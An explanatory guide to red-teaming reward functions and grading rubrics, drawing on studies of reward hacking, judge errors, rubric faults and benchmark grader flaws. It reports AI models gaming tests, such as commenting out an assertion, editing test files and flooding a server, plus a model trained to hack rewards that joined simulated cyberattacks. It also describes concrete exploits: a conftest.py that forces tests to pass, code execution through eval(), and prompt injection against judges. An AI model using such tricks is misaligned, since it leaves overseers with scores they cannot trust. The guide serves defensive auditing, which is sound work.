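# How to Red-Team a Reward Function or Grading Rubric

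## Rewards, rubrics and what counts as a loophole

Red-teaming a reward function means searching, before anyone relies on it, for work that scores high without doing the task. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to a response, or to a whole run of an AI system that takes many actions. Developers use these scores to train and test models, and in both uses the scores are unreliable if a trick scores as high as good work. Researchers call the use of such tricks reward hacking. The term "red team" comes from security testing, where one group plays the attacker so that the defenders can find their weak points before a real attacker does.

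Many reward functions are rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, whose results add up to a score. The grader applies the reward and may be a script, a suite of software tests, a person or a language model. A language model in this role is called a judge. The grader is called a "verifier" in many papers.

### How a score drives training and testing

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the better-scoring ones become more likely. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues applied this to medical and scientific questions. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses to each question, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored them against a rubric of 7 to 20 items specific to that question. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compared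 each response's score with the average of the 16, then made responses like the above-average ones more likely and responses like the below-average ones less likely.

Suppose fifteen of the sixteen responses in such a group are honest attempts that score 0.60 each, and the sixteenth uses a trick and scores 0.90. The average is about 0.62. The trick scores 0.28 above it, so training makes the trick more likely, while each honest attempt scores slightly below average and becomes slightly less likely. Even if the trick first appeared by chance, later batches will probably contain more of it. If the trick had also scored 0.60, the group would have given no signal, and training on it would not have made the trick any less likely.

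The same kind of score also serves as a test result. *Background*, a page on cheating from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes AI evaluations as sets of tasks that correspond to real problems, combined with automatic grading functions. Sometimes one collection of rubrics is used for both training and testing. HealthBench is a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 of its prompts and tested on 1,000 others. If the training and test rubrics share a loophole, a model that exploits it can raise both scores, so the test result won't reveal the problem.

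### The scoring formula

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the score of a rubric with positive and negative criteria as

$$R=\frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{k:\,w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. A positive criterion describes something good and adds its weight to the total when the response has it. A negative criterion describes a fault and adds the absolute value of its weight when the fault is absent. Dividing the total by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights keeps the score between 0 and 1.

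One HealthBench question comes from a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reprints three of its criteria:

- +9 for direct instruction on relieving the strain and improving posture
- +6 for advice to text less and call more
- −5 if the response does not advise seeking professional help should headaches, tingling or weakness get worse, or numbness develop

If these criteria are the whole rubric, a response that explains the posture exercises but leaves out the texting advice and never mentions a doctor scores 9/20, or 0.45. It earns 9 points for the first criterion, none for the second, and none for the third because the fault is present. Adding one sentence on when to see a doctor raises the score to 14/20, or 0.70, whatever the quality of the rest.

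*OPD Before RL* instead adds up the awarded weights, including negative ones, and divides by the sum of the positive weights. The first response then scores (9 − 5)/15, about 0.27, and the improved one scores 9/15, or 0.60. A blank response would score below zero. For any one rubric, the two conventions rank responses in the same order because each score is a linear function of the other. But the gap between these two responses is 0.33 under this convention and 0.25 under the other, so scores from the two formulas aren't comparable.

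Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative weights by wording each pitfall positively, such as "The response avoids misinformation". The arithmetic is the same as in the formula above. They also tried giving the judge the whole list and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. That version did best overall in their experiments, but it gives an auditor no verdicts on individual criteria to inspect. A grader that runs code also fits the formula, as a rubric whose only criterion is whether the tests pass.

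### Loopholes, exploits and the lead

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a reward going wrong. A response names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The response gets full marks because the rubric, which a language model generated, has a criterion for the capital but no other fact.

A loophole is a fault in the reward, in this case that it doesn't penalize false additions. An exploit is one concrete response or run that uses a loophole. A response that put Paris in South America, or gave it a population of forty, would be a different exploit of the same loophole, so a long list of exploits may come from one loophole. An honest solution earns its score by doing the task as intended, which here means naming Paris and, if the response mentions the continent, getting it right.

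The lead is the exploit's score minus the honest solution's score under the same rubric. In the Paris case, both score 1, so the lead is 0. If a second criterion of equal weight requires that the response not misstate where Paris is, the exploit drops to 0.5 while the honest solution stays at 1, so the lead becomes −0.5.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a study of rubrics written by language models, counts a rubric as exploited when a dishonest answer scores the same as or higher than a fixed honest one. A harsh rubric that gives both answers low scores but keeps the honest one ahead does not count, because the study measures resistance to gaming, not difficulty. Yang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the response gets full marks and a separate judge confirms a defect that substantially lowers its quality. If a dishonest answer scores 0.7 and the honest one scores 0.6, the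 rubric is exploited by the *ImpossibleRubrics* definition, but the attack fails under Yang and colleagues' definition because the answer did not get full marks.

The lead also depends on the choice of honest solution. Suppose an expert's answer scores 0.9, an exploit 0.7 and the model's own honest attempts about 0.4. The exploit trails the expert, and an auditor who made only that comparison would pass the rubric. In training, however, the exploit competes with the model's own attempts, and there it wins. (Theorists also have a formal definition of a hackable reward, which concerns whole patterns of behaviour and not single responses.)

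### Where the fault lies

A rubric can also fail because a criterion is loosely worded. In another example from Yang and colleagues, a criterion asked for a definition without making clear what convergence means, and a response that described the concept wrongly still received full marks. The rubric writer has to spell out that criterion, whereas the Paris rubric omits something and needs a new one.

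A sound rubric can also fail because the grader misapplies it. Mahmoud and colleagues had several judges grade a model's responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, then compared their verdicts on each criterion with the majority vote of a panel of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini, the judge Gunjal and colleagues had used, gave credit that the panel refused on 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the scientific ones. For a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 4.8% and 5.5%. The panel can be wrong too, but its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another on comparable benchmarks.

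Experiments can separate grader faults from rubric faults. If better graders, given the same response and rubric, deny the credit that the first grader gave, the first grader was at fault. If strong graders all give the credit but strong judges who never see the rubric find the response poor, the rubric is suspect. Mahmoud and colleagues made both comparisons. Even after training with the stronger judge, graders with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without the rubric preferred the model from before training, so using a better judge does not fix a rubric with gaps.

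It can be hard to tell loose wording from careless grading. If a criterion requires two named facts and the grader gives credit to an answer with only one, the fault is in the grading, because the wording was clear enough. But careful graders may disagree in good faith about whether an answer covers "the main risks", and only rewriting the criterion will resolve that.

### Cheats, failures and surprises

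The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched the logs of its past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluators implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. In a clear example from NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations*, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion fail (an assertion is a check that stops a program when a condition does not hold). The fix required removing duplicate keys and values, but the model commented out the assertion instead, and the tests passed.

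For measurement purposes, NIST counts a violation of the evaluator's intent as cheating, even if the prompt didn't forbid it and the model didn't understand that it was unwelcome. An auditor therefore has to write down the evaluator's intent for the task before judging any run.

In an honest failure, the model tries to repair the bug, gets it wrong and correctly scores low. If correct work scores low, the grader is too strict, which is a fault but not a loophole. Some attempts to cheat also earn nothing. Every model in CAISI's analysis of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, tried on at least one task to guess the secret string that proves success, but no guess worked. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, five models edited the test files and gained nothing because the scoring system restores those files before grading. Such runs are evidence about the models, but they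 show only that these particular tricks fail to earn reward.

Loopholes are harder to distinguish from solutions that are legitimate but unexpected. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) contrasts two cases. Designers who wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block upside down. The Go program AlphaGo, playing Lee Sedol, made Move 37, which surprised human experts and proved pivotal. Both solutions served the stated objective in an unforeseen way, but AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win at Go, whereas the height of the bottom face was only a proxy for stacking. Krakovna and colleagues concede that such solutions lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart.

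A useful test is whether the person who set the task would accept the result if they knew how the agent got it. On CVE-Bench, an agent has to attack a server through a specified software vulnerability, and some tasks count as solved when the server stops responding. GPT-4o sent one server an endless stream of random data until it went down. This was an exploit because it didn't use the specified vulnerability, though it would have been an honest solution if the task had been to take the server offline by any means. Such exploits made up at least 4.8% of the logs on CAISI's internal version of the benchmark, while the cheats CAISI found on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified each accounted for 0.1% to 0.3%.

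### History

People worried about gamed measures long before AI training. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The better-known wording came later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr wrote about the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists reward hacking among five practical research problems. It gives the hypothetical example of a robot that is rewarded when an office is free of messes and disables its own vision so that it won't find any. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna started a public list of real cases, which grew from 30 entries to about 60 by 2020. Her post *Specification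 gaming examples in AI* limits the list to clear hacks and leaves out solutions that are merely poor.

### Auditing before use

Recent experiments give a further reason to look for loopholes before training starts. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a model, "Hacker-Opus", that was trained to hack its rewards and then placed in simulated versions of recent unauthorised cyberattacks. Hacker-Opus took part in every simulated attack, including one on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain an answer key. The version without the reward-hacking training never made an unauthorised attack. Ordinary behavioural evaluations gave very little sign that anything was wrong with Hacker-Opus. The paper tentatively concludes that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind the real incidents. Because the experimenters taught the hacking on purpose,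 the result does not show how often ordinary training has this effect.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported after security incidents of its own that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment so severe. It added that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour. If the damage is this hard to see in a finished model, it seems wise to inspect the reward first. An audit has five steps:

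1. Search for responses and runs that score high without doing the task.
2. Confirm that each one really earns the score and really fails the task, and group those that share a loophole.
3. Sort the confirmed exploits by the evidence that reveals them: the finished output, or the trajectory, which is the full record of the run, with its actions, tool calls, file changes and any visible reasoning.
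4. Revise the rubric or the grader to close the loophole.
5. Re-attack the revision with a fresh search, because replaying the old exploit tests only the old exploit.

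## The kinds of loophole found in rubrics and graders

Many of the loopholes researchers have found fall into a few recurring kinds, so an auditor can start with a list of likely places to look. Rubrics read by a judge and graders that run code need separate lists. A judge can misread an answer or favour its style. A script applies its rule exactly, but the rule may be wrong, and the AI system under test often works on the same machine as the script.

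### Credit that a criterion does not allow

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often a judge gives undeserved credit while a model trains on its scores. They trained Qwen2.5-7B in four separate runs, two on medical questions and two on science questions. In each pair, one run used the weaker judge GPT-4o-mini and the other used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, the training judge graded the model's answers to 300 test prompts, and so did a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose verdicts never entered the reward.

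Their main measure is the exploitation rate. It covers only the criteria for which the model has just gained credit, and gives the share of that credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$E_t=\frac{\sum_{c\in R_t} w_c}{\sum_{c\in C_t} w_c}$$

Here $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$. $C_t$ is the set of criteria, across all the test prompts, that the training judge credits at checkpoint $t$ but did not credit at the previous one. $R_t$ is the subset of $C_t$ that all three panel judges reject. If the model gains credit for three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the first, the rate is 5/10, or 50%. The measure is cautious, because the rate would be zero if even one panel judge had accepted that criterion.

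With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% on the medical questions and between 19% and 28% on the science questions, with no upward trend. Larger models did no better with the weak judge. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 also started near 39% on the medical questions and rose by about 25 points.

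Random grading errors could also explain a rising rate, since they make up more of a model's new credits once it has learned most of what it can do without exploiting the grader. But the answers from the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini also got worse later in training. Its score on HealthBench, which was not used in training, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

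Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 explained in a sentence why each error happened, and the explanations fell into three groups of similar size. One criterion from the medical rubrics illustrates all three. It requires the response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (thinner blood). The responses below are invented.

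- Partly met compound criteria (36.0%): a response says that plasma volume outgrows red cell mass but never mentions the thinner blood, and the judge gives full credit. Most errors in this group involved a missing half of an "A and B" requirement. A few involved a short count, such as two symptoms where the criterion asked for three.
- Implied content treated as stated (34.6%): a response says that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge fills in the cause, which the response never gives. In about half of this group, the response did make the main claim but left out a reason, contrast or qualification that the criterion required.
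- Imprecise matching (29.4%): a response says that the body makes more blood during pregnancy. That is on the right topic, but it isn't the claim about plasma and red cells.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. An auditor who switches to a better judge should therefore keep testing for the same errors and expect to find fewer of them. The percentages are approximate because language models described and sorted the cases.

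The judges made these errors even though their instructions told them to reject a criterion if any part was missing. The instructions also made an exception: a response does not need every listed example when the criterion says "such as", "for example" or "including". A response that mentions only fever can then pass a criterion that asks for "the warning signs, including fever, confusion and a stiff neck", even if the criterion's writer meant to require all three. An auditor therefore needs to read the grading instructions as well as the rubric.

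Sending every criterion to three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a check that needs no outside judge. They sampled ten answers with the rubric in the model's prompt, then compared the probability the model gave those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. This measure tracked the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. When the model trained with the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training while the judge's scores kept rising. The check can show that something has gone wrong, but not which criterion is at fault.

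### Biases in the judge

A judge can also reward features that no criterion mentions. These biases are hard to study in ordinary training because several act at once and nobody knows the true quality of an answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one known bias at a time. Their test environment, CHERRL, computes the reward as

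$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the judge's normal score and $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects the planted feature and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 0.5, so an answer with a clean score of 0.4 and the planted feature received 0.9. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks.

The researchers planted four biases. The lexical bias rewarded particular words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and closing lines with "feel free" on HealthBench. The tone bias rewarded blessings and reassuring sign-offs. The self-praise bias rewarded claims that the answer had met the user's needs, and the format bias rewarded a fixed layout, such as exactly three headed sections. The model learned to exploit the planted bias in six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset. The researchers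 suspect that in the two exceptions, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, the behaviour was too rare for the model to come across it in time.

A bias is more discoverable the earlier a model starts to exploit it in training. Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the step at which the reward had pulled away from the clean score and the planted feature had become common among high-scoring answers. This ranged from step 68 for tone on HealthBench to step 478 for self-praise on VerInstruct.

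They attribute the difference to how often the feature already accompanied good answers. For the first 60 steps of each run, they divided the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both. Self-praise had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57 on the two datasets, and hacking took more than 450 steps to start. Format had a ratio of 0.86 and took about 300 steps. The lexical and tone biases had ratios between 0.91 and 1.09 and took between 68 and 116 steps. This is probably because training on good answers also reinforces whatever habits come with them. The pattern is a correlation across six runs of one small model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

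A bias is more exploitable if the model can quickly produce more of the rewarded feature once it has found it. In five of the six runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the start of hacking. The exception was the format bias. When asked directly to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded every time with the words, 99% of the time with the tone and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% with the layout. Changing the size of the bonus had little effect on how quickly use of the layout rose. Going from 20% to 30% took about 140 steps whether $\alpha$ was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

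An auditor should assess how quickly a bias appears separately from how much harm it does, because a bias that appears late can still do great harm. Self-praise was the last bias to appear on both datasets, and a trial run of 200 steps would have missed it each time. On HealthBench it also did the most damage. The model scored 36.1 after training with this bias, against 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias.

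### What the rubric leaves out

A better judge does not fix a rubric with gaps. On 500 prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the same model before training, both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. With ties excluded, the majority vote switched from the trained model to the untrained one on 304 of the remaining 432 prompts when the rubric was removed.

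The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. With training, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82, and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800.

Most of the rubric weight encouraged this. The researchers sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to things it should avoid or get right throughout. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way the answer could be wrong, padded or misleading. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, where the share of satisfied criteria rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A stock sentence about seeing a doctor can satisfy such a criterion on almost any medical question. The share of satisfied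 constraints, such as not inventing eligibility rules, fell from 59.4% to 53.0%.

The instructions for judging without a rubric included conciseness among the qualities to rate and said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate answer, which may have exaggerated the preference for the untrained model. The drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, because all three judges found it. The same trained model's overall rating also fell less on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the rubric weight goes to things to avoid or get right, than on the other medical prompts. It fell from 4.64 to 4.41 on HealthBench and from 4.91 to 3.89 on the others. That fits the explanation, but nobody in the study retrained the model on a rebalanced rubric to test it.

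### Faults in rubrics written by models

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed breakdown of how rubrics fail. In its system, RRI, one language model writes tasks and rubrics and another learns from them. During training, the researchers scored several answers to each task with the rubric and also ranked the same answers without it. They recorded a case whenever the answer with the top rubric score was outside the best group in the ranking and an answer from that group scored at least 0.15 lower on the rubric. They treated the top scorer as the exploit and the lower-scoring answer as the honest solution.

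GPT-5.5 then sorted 12,147 cases by what the reward got wrong. The tasks imitated three benchmarks: HealthBench Professional in medicine, PRBench in finance and law, and ProfBench, which asks for expert reports in science, finance and consulting.

| Fault | Medicine | Finance and law | Expert reports | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed negatives | 33% | 39% | 22% | 33% |
| Ambiguous criteria | 35% | 21% | 21% | 29% |
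| Faulty answer keys | 9% | 14% | 32% | 14% |
| Fabricated citations | 10% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Missed positives | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

In the remaining 17%, the supposedly honest answer turned out to be no better than the supposed exploit, so there was no loophole.

A missed negative is an error that no criterion penalizes. In a report on entering a new market, one answer treated the entire market as the company's revenue and recommended going ahead at once. It scored 0.68 against 0.32 for the honest answer, because all three criteria covered only the arithmetic of market size. In the Paris example from *Rubric Armor*, a response that put the city in Asia got full marks for the same reason.

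Ambiguous criteria address the right content but leave open what satisfies them. If a criterion says an answer should mention something "in some way", a passing remark can earn credit. Ambiguity can also lower the score of a good answer. Two interchangeable medical notes scored 1.00 and 0.68 because one used the criterion's term for a body structure and the other used an accepted synonym. The risk is greatest in rubrics with one to three criteria, where a single verdict can move the score from 1.00 to 0.00.

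Correct work loses points when the answer key is wrong. In one finance task, the rubric used a tax rate that no longer applied by the transaction date, and an answer with the correct rate scored lower. These errors were most common in the expert-report tasks, where many rubrics were short lists of numbers that the rubric-writing model had calculated but never checked.

Fabricated citations raise an answer's score when a criterion requires evidence that the judge cannot look up. One rubric required named studies with sample sizes and relapse rates, on a question that no trial had addressed. An answer with invented studies scored 0.69, while the honest answer, which reported that there were no trials, scored 0.14.

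A missed positive, the opposite of a missed negative, is something the task requires but the rubric has no criterion for. For example, a rubric might score the first steps of a calculation but not the decision that depends on them, so a response that only lists those steps gets full marks. Dai and colleagues found very few missed positives, which they attribute to the fact that the exploits in their runs usually added content and seldom withheld it. The sorting method also kept the number low, because GPT-5.5 gave each case the first category that applied from a fixed list, and missed positives came last. The other categories are not cleanly separate either. In about two thirds of the cases it attributed to either missed negatives or ambiguous criteria, GPT-5.5 named the other of the two as its second choice.

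Both studies find that missing penalties are a major weakness, although they measured it differently. They differ more on loose matching. When a judge accepts a passing mention as a full statement, Mahmoud and colleagues count it as the judge's error if the whole panel disagrees with the judge. Dai and colleagues blame the criterion if its wording allows a weak reading. An auditor can settle such cases by checking whether strong judges agree on the verdict.

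### Graders that run code or inspect files

Tests of AI agents usually score what the agent has done on a computer and not only what it has written. The agent works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, and a grading program then runs tests or reads the files left behind. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, a different group from the CHERRL researchers, reviewed known cheats on such tests and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes. With an automated auditing system called BenchJack, they then found 219 flaws in ten widely used benchmarks. Their classes, with an example of each, are:

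- Isolation failure: the agent can change the environment in which the grader runs. SWE-bench Verified restores its listed test files before grading, which is why the edits that CAISI found there gained nothing, but it leaves new files in place. An agent can add a file called `conftest.py`, which the testing tool loads automatically, and nine lines of code in it make every test report a pass.
- Answers shipped with the test: the agent can read the reference answers. NetArena, a benchmark for managing computer networks, has one application whose 5,000 questions and answers are all in its public code repository. An agent with access to the repository can look up each question and copy the answer.
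- Remote code execution in the grader: the grader runs the agent's text as a program. One part of AgentBench passes certain answers to Python's `eval()` function, which executes them. A single answer can replace the function that compares results, so that every later answer passes.
- Prompt injection against a judge: the agent's answer contains instructions to the judge. WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, pastes the answer into the judge's prompt with nothing to mark where it starts or ends, so a sentence in the answer can tell the judge to mark it correct.
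- Weak string matching: the grader accepts any response that contains the right words. On many WebArena tasks the right answer is a small number or a yes or no, and a response that lists every number from 0 to 999, followed by "yes" and "no", will pass.
- Evaluation logic gaps: the code checks something other than success. In MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the grader catches any error that occurs during scoring and returns an empty score, which later code does not treat as a failure. A submission in the right format but with invalid values can take advantage of this.
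- Trusting untrusted output: the grader accepts a result that the agent could have written. FrontierSWE, a benchmark of hard programming tasks, takes the final reward from a file in a folder that the agent can write to. An agent can put a winning score there in advance, and the score stands if the test script stops early.
- Excessive permissions: the agent has powers that the task doesn't require. A container in AgentBench runs with administrator rights and can control the container software of the machine that hosts it. An agent that gets its own code to run in that container could take over the whole machine.

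Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark on their own, but they make other flaws more dangerous. In AgentBench, the `eval()` flaw allows the agent to run code, and the extra permissions let that code reach the host machine. BenchJack rated remote code execution as the most severe class, and prompt injection and weak string matching as comparatively mild.

The classes overlap. Wang and colleagues describe the `conftest.py` exploit as an isolation failure in their examples, but their benchmark table lists SWE-bench Verified under the class for trusting untrusted output. Both labels fit, since the agent's file runs alongside the tests and the grader then accepts whatever the tests report. The classes are more useful as a checklist than as a way to count flaws, because two auditors could easily put the same flaw in different classes.

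### One task or every task

Most of the flaws that BenchJack reported affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. The tasks in a benchmark differ in content, but they usually share the container setup, the program that launches the tests, and the code that reads the results. An exploit of these shared parts doesn't depend on the task's content. The `conftest.py` file makes tests pass regardless of the bug that the agent was supposed to fix, so the same file works on almost every task in SWE-bench Verified.

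A logic gap usually affects the check for only one task. Suppose a test is meant to check whether a program sorts lists correctly, but it only tries one list. An agent can pass by hard-coding the sorted version of that list, but that won't help it on a task about parsing dates, so each gap needs its own exploit. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, fifty such gaps in separate tasks would expose 10% of the benchmark, while one flaw in the infrastructure that all the tasks share could expose all of it.

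How much a flaw matters depends on where it sits in the code, and its class is only a rough guide to that. The MLE-bench example is a logic gap, but it is in the code that scores every competition, so it exposes them all. An auditor with little time should therefore read the shared code first.

The same reasoning applies to rubrics. In HealthBench, each conversation has its own rubric, so a missing penalty in one rubric can be exploited only in that conversation. But all the conversations share the same judge and grading instructions. If the judge rewards self-praise, or the instructions accept one example in place of three, a model can exploit that in any conversation.

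### Wording, grader and environment

The two lists can be combined according to where the fault lies.

| Location of the fault | Rubrics read by a judge | Graders that run code or inspect files |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the rule | Missing penalties or requirements, ambiguous criteria, wrong answer keys, demands for evidence that the judge cannot check | Weak string matching, evaluation logic gaps |
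| Grader | Credit for partial, implied or imprecise matches; a taste for certain words, tones, layouts or self-praise; prompt injection | Running the agent's text as code, accepting results that the agent could have written |
| Environment | Rare if the judge sees only the finished text | Isolation failure, answers within the agent's reach, excessive permissions |

A judge can depart from even a clear criterion, but a script always follows its rule, so if a script accepts a list of a thousand numbers as the answer "7", the rule was too loose. The table therefore puts weak string matching under wording, even though the rule is written in code.

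Some loopholes depend on faults in two places. The false reward in FrontierSWE works because the environment lets the agent write to the folder and the grader accepts what is there. Fabricated citations are also borderline. The table lists them under wording because the criterion requires evidence that the judge cannot check, but the criterion might be sound if the judge could search for the studies.

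An audit that looks only at the scoring rule can easily miss environment faults. In the `conftest.py` case, the SWE-bench tests themselves contain no errors, so an auditor could read all of them without finding the loophole. To find it, the auditor has to know which files the agent can create, which of them survive until grading, and which programs will load them.

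## How an attacker searches for exploits

An automated search for exploits usually repeats a short cycle. A language model, the attacker, receives a task and some information about how the grader works. It produces a response or a run meant to score high without doing the task. The grader scores the attempt, and a separate check determines whether it was a cheat. The attacker may see a record of what happened before it tries again. The search ends when it meets a stopping rule.

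### Attacking a rubric

Yang and colleagues give their attacker the user's question, the current rubric and a memory of earlier attacks. The attacker has to write a response that meets every criterion and name a defect in it, such as the wrong continent in the Paris response. A separate judge looks for that defect only if the response gets full marks.

The attacker in Dai and colleagues' system also sees the rubric. Its instructions are to write an answer that satisfies as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. The grader scores both, and the attacker wins unless the honest answer scores at least 0.20 higher. The attacker therefore doesn't need full marks or a named defect, and it can win even with the lower score, for instance 0.55 against 0.70.

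Dai and colleagues classified nearly 99% of the model-written tasks and rubrics as hackable. The wide margin probably explains part of that figure. The quality of the honest answer also matters, because a poor answer written without the rubric will often lose to one written to fit it.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the attacker needs to write out its exploits. They revised rubrics after different kinds of attack, then measured how often each set scored the better of two responses higher.

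| Attack used to revise the rubrics | Average accuracy over nine test sets |
|---|---|
| None | 70.1% |
| The attacker describes possible defects but writes no response | 71.7% |
| The attacker writes a response that meets the rubric, with no deliberate defect | 72.8% |
| The attacker writes a response with a deliberate defect, and a judge confirms it | 77.1% |

On a set of difficult chat questions, describing defects without writing a response did worse than no attack (69.1% against 74.7%). Revisions based on imagined defects can penalize good answers. Both weaker versions also skipped the judge's confirmation. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the gain came from writing the exploits and how much from checking them, so a human auditor should do both.

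### Attacking grading code

BenchJack, Wang and colleagues' auditing system, runs a coding agent through three stages. In the first, the agent sets up the benchmark and identifies where an evaluation starts, which functions compute the score, what environment the tested model works in, and where the grader handles anything the model can change. It also lists the benchmark's tasks so it can link later findings to them.

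In the second stage, the agent compares this map with the eight flaw classes and records each suspected flaw with its location, an explanation and a severity rating. Simple code searches help with some classes, for example by finding any use of `eval()` in the grader. Logic errors are harder to find this way, so the agent also reads the designs of individual tasks.

In the third stage, the auditing agent turns the findings into a working exploit, runs it to see what it scores, and keeps improving it to cover as many tasks as possible. The exploit has to start the benchmark in the official way and use an ordinary agent that has not altered the benchmark beforehand. Although the auditing agent can read everything while it searches, the finished exploit can rely only on information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation.

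BenchJack produced working exploits for all ten benchmarks in the study. It got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. A high score confirms only the flaws that the exploit used, which may not include every one of the 219 flaws that BenchJack recorded.

Wang and colleagues also wrote a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. Six of its seven categories cover isolation, input handling, the robustness of language-model judges, the robustness of scoring, evaluation logic and the agent's permissions. The seventh covers whether the benchmark underwent trial attacks before release. Because somebody has to answer the questions again for every new benchmark and revision, the researchers automated the work.

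### Instructions, memory and stopping

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that alternates between attacking and repairing the graders of tasks that an agent carries out on a computer. A "hacker" model attacks the grader, and a "fixer" revises it. The method uses a "solver" or a reference solution to check that honest work still passes. The table compares this hacker with the other attackers.

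| Study | What the attacker sees | Its goal | What the system remembers | When the search stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Question and rubric | Full marks with a named defect | Past attacks, their outcomes and accepted revisions | After seven rounds, or three in a row without an accepted revision |
| Dai and colleagues | Task and rubric | The most useless answer that still scores | Confirmed exploits, which guide the writing of later tasks and rubrics | When the honest answer leads by 0.20, or after two repair rounds |
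| Wang and colleagues | The whole benchmark | The highest score without solving a task | A map of the grading code and a list of flaws | When it has a working exploit that covers as many tasks as it can manage |
| Zhong and colleagues | Task, working environment and, in most rounds, the grader's code | Full reward without solving the task | Summaries of failed attempts in the current round, with the grader's output | After three failed attempts in one round, or ten rounds |

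The instructions have to rule out honest work. Zhong and colleagues tell the hacker that a legitimate solution does not count. Models don't always follow such instructions. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three models to cheat on command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 1,027 of 2,462 attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 38 of 2,163. An honest solution doesn't show whether the grader can be fooled, so an auditor shouldn't count these runs as failed attacks.

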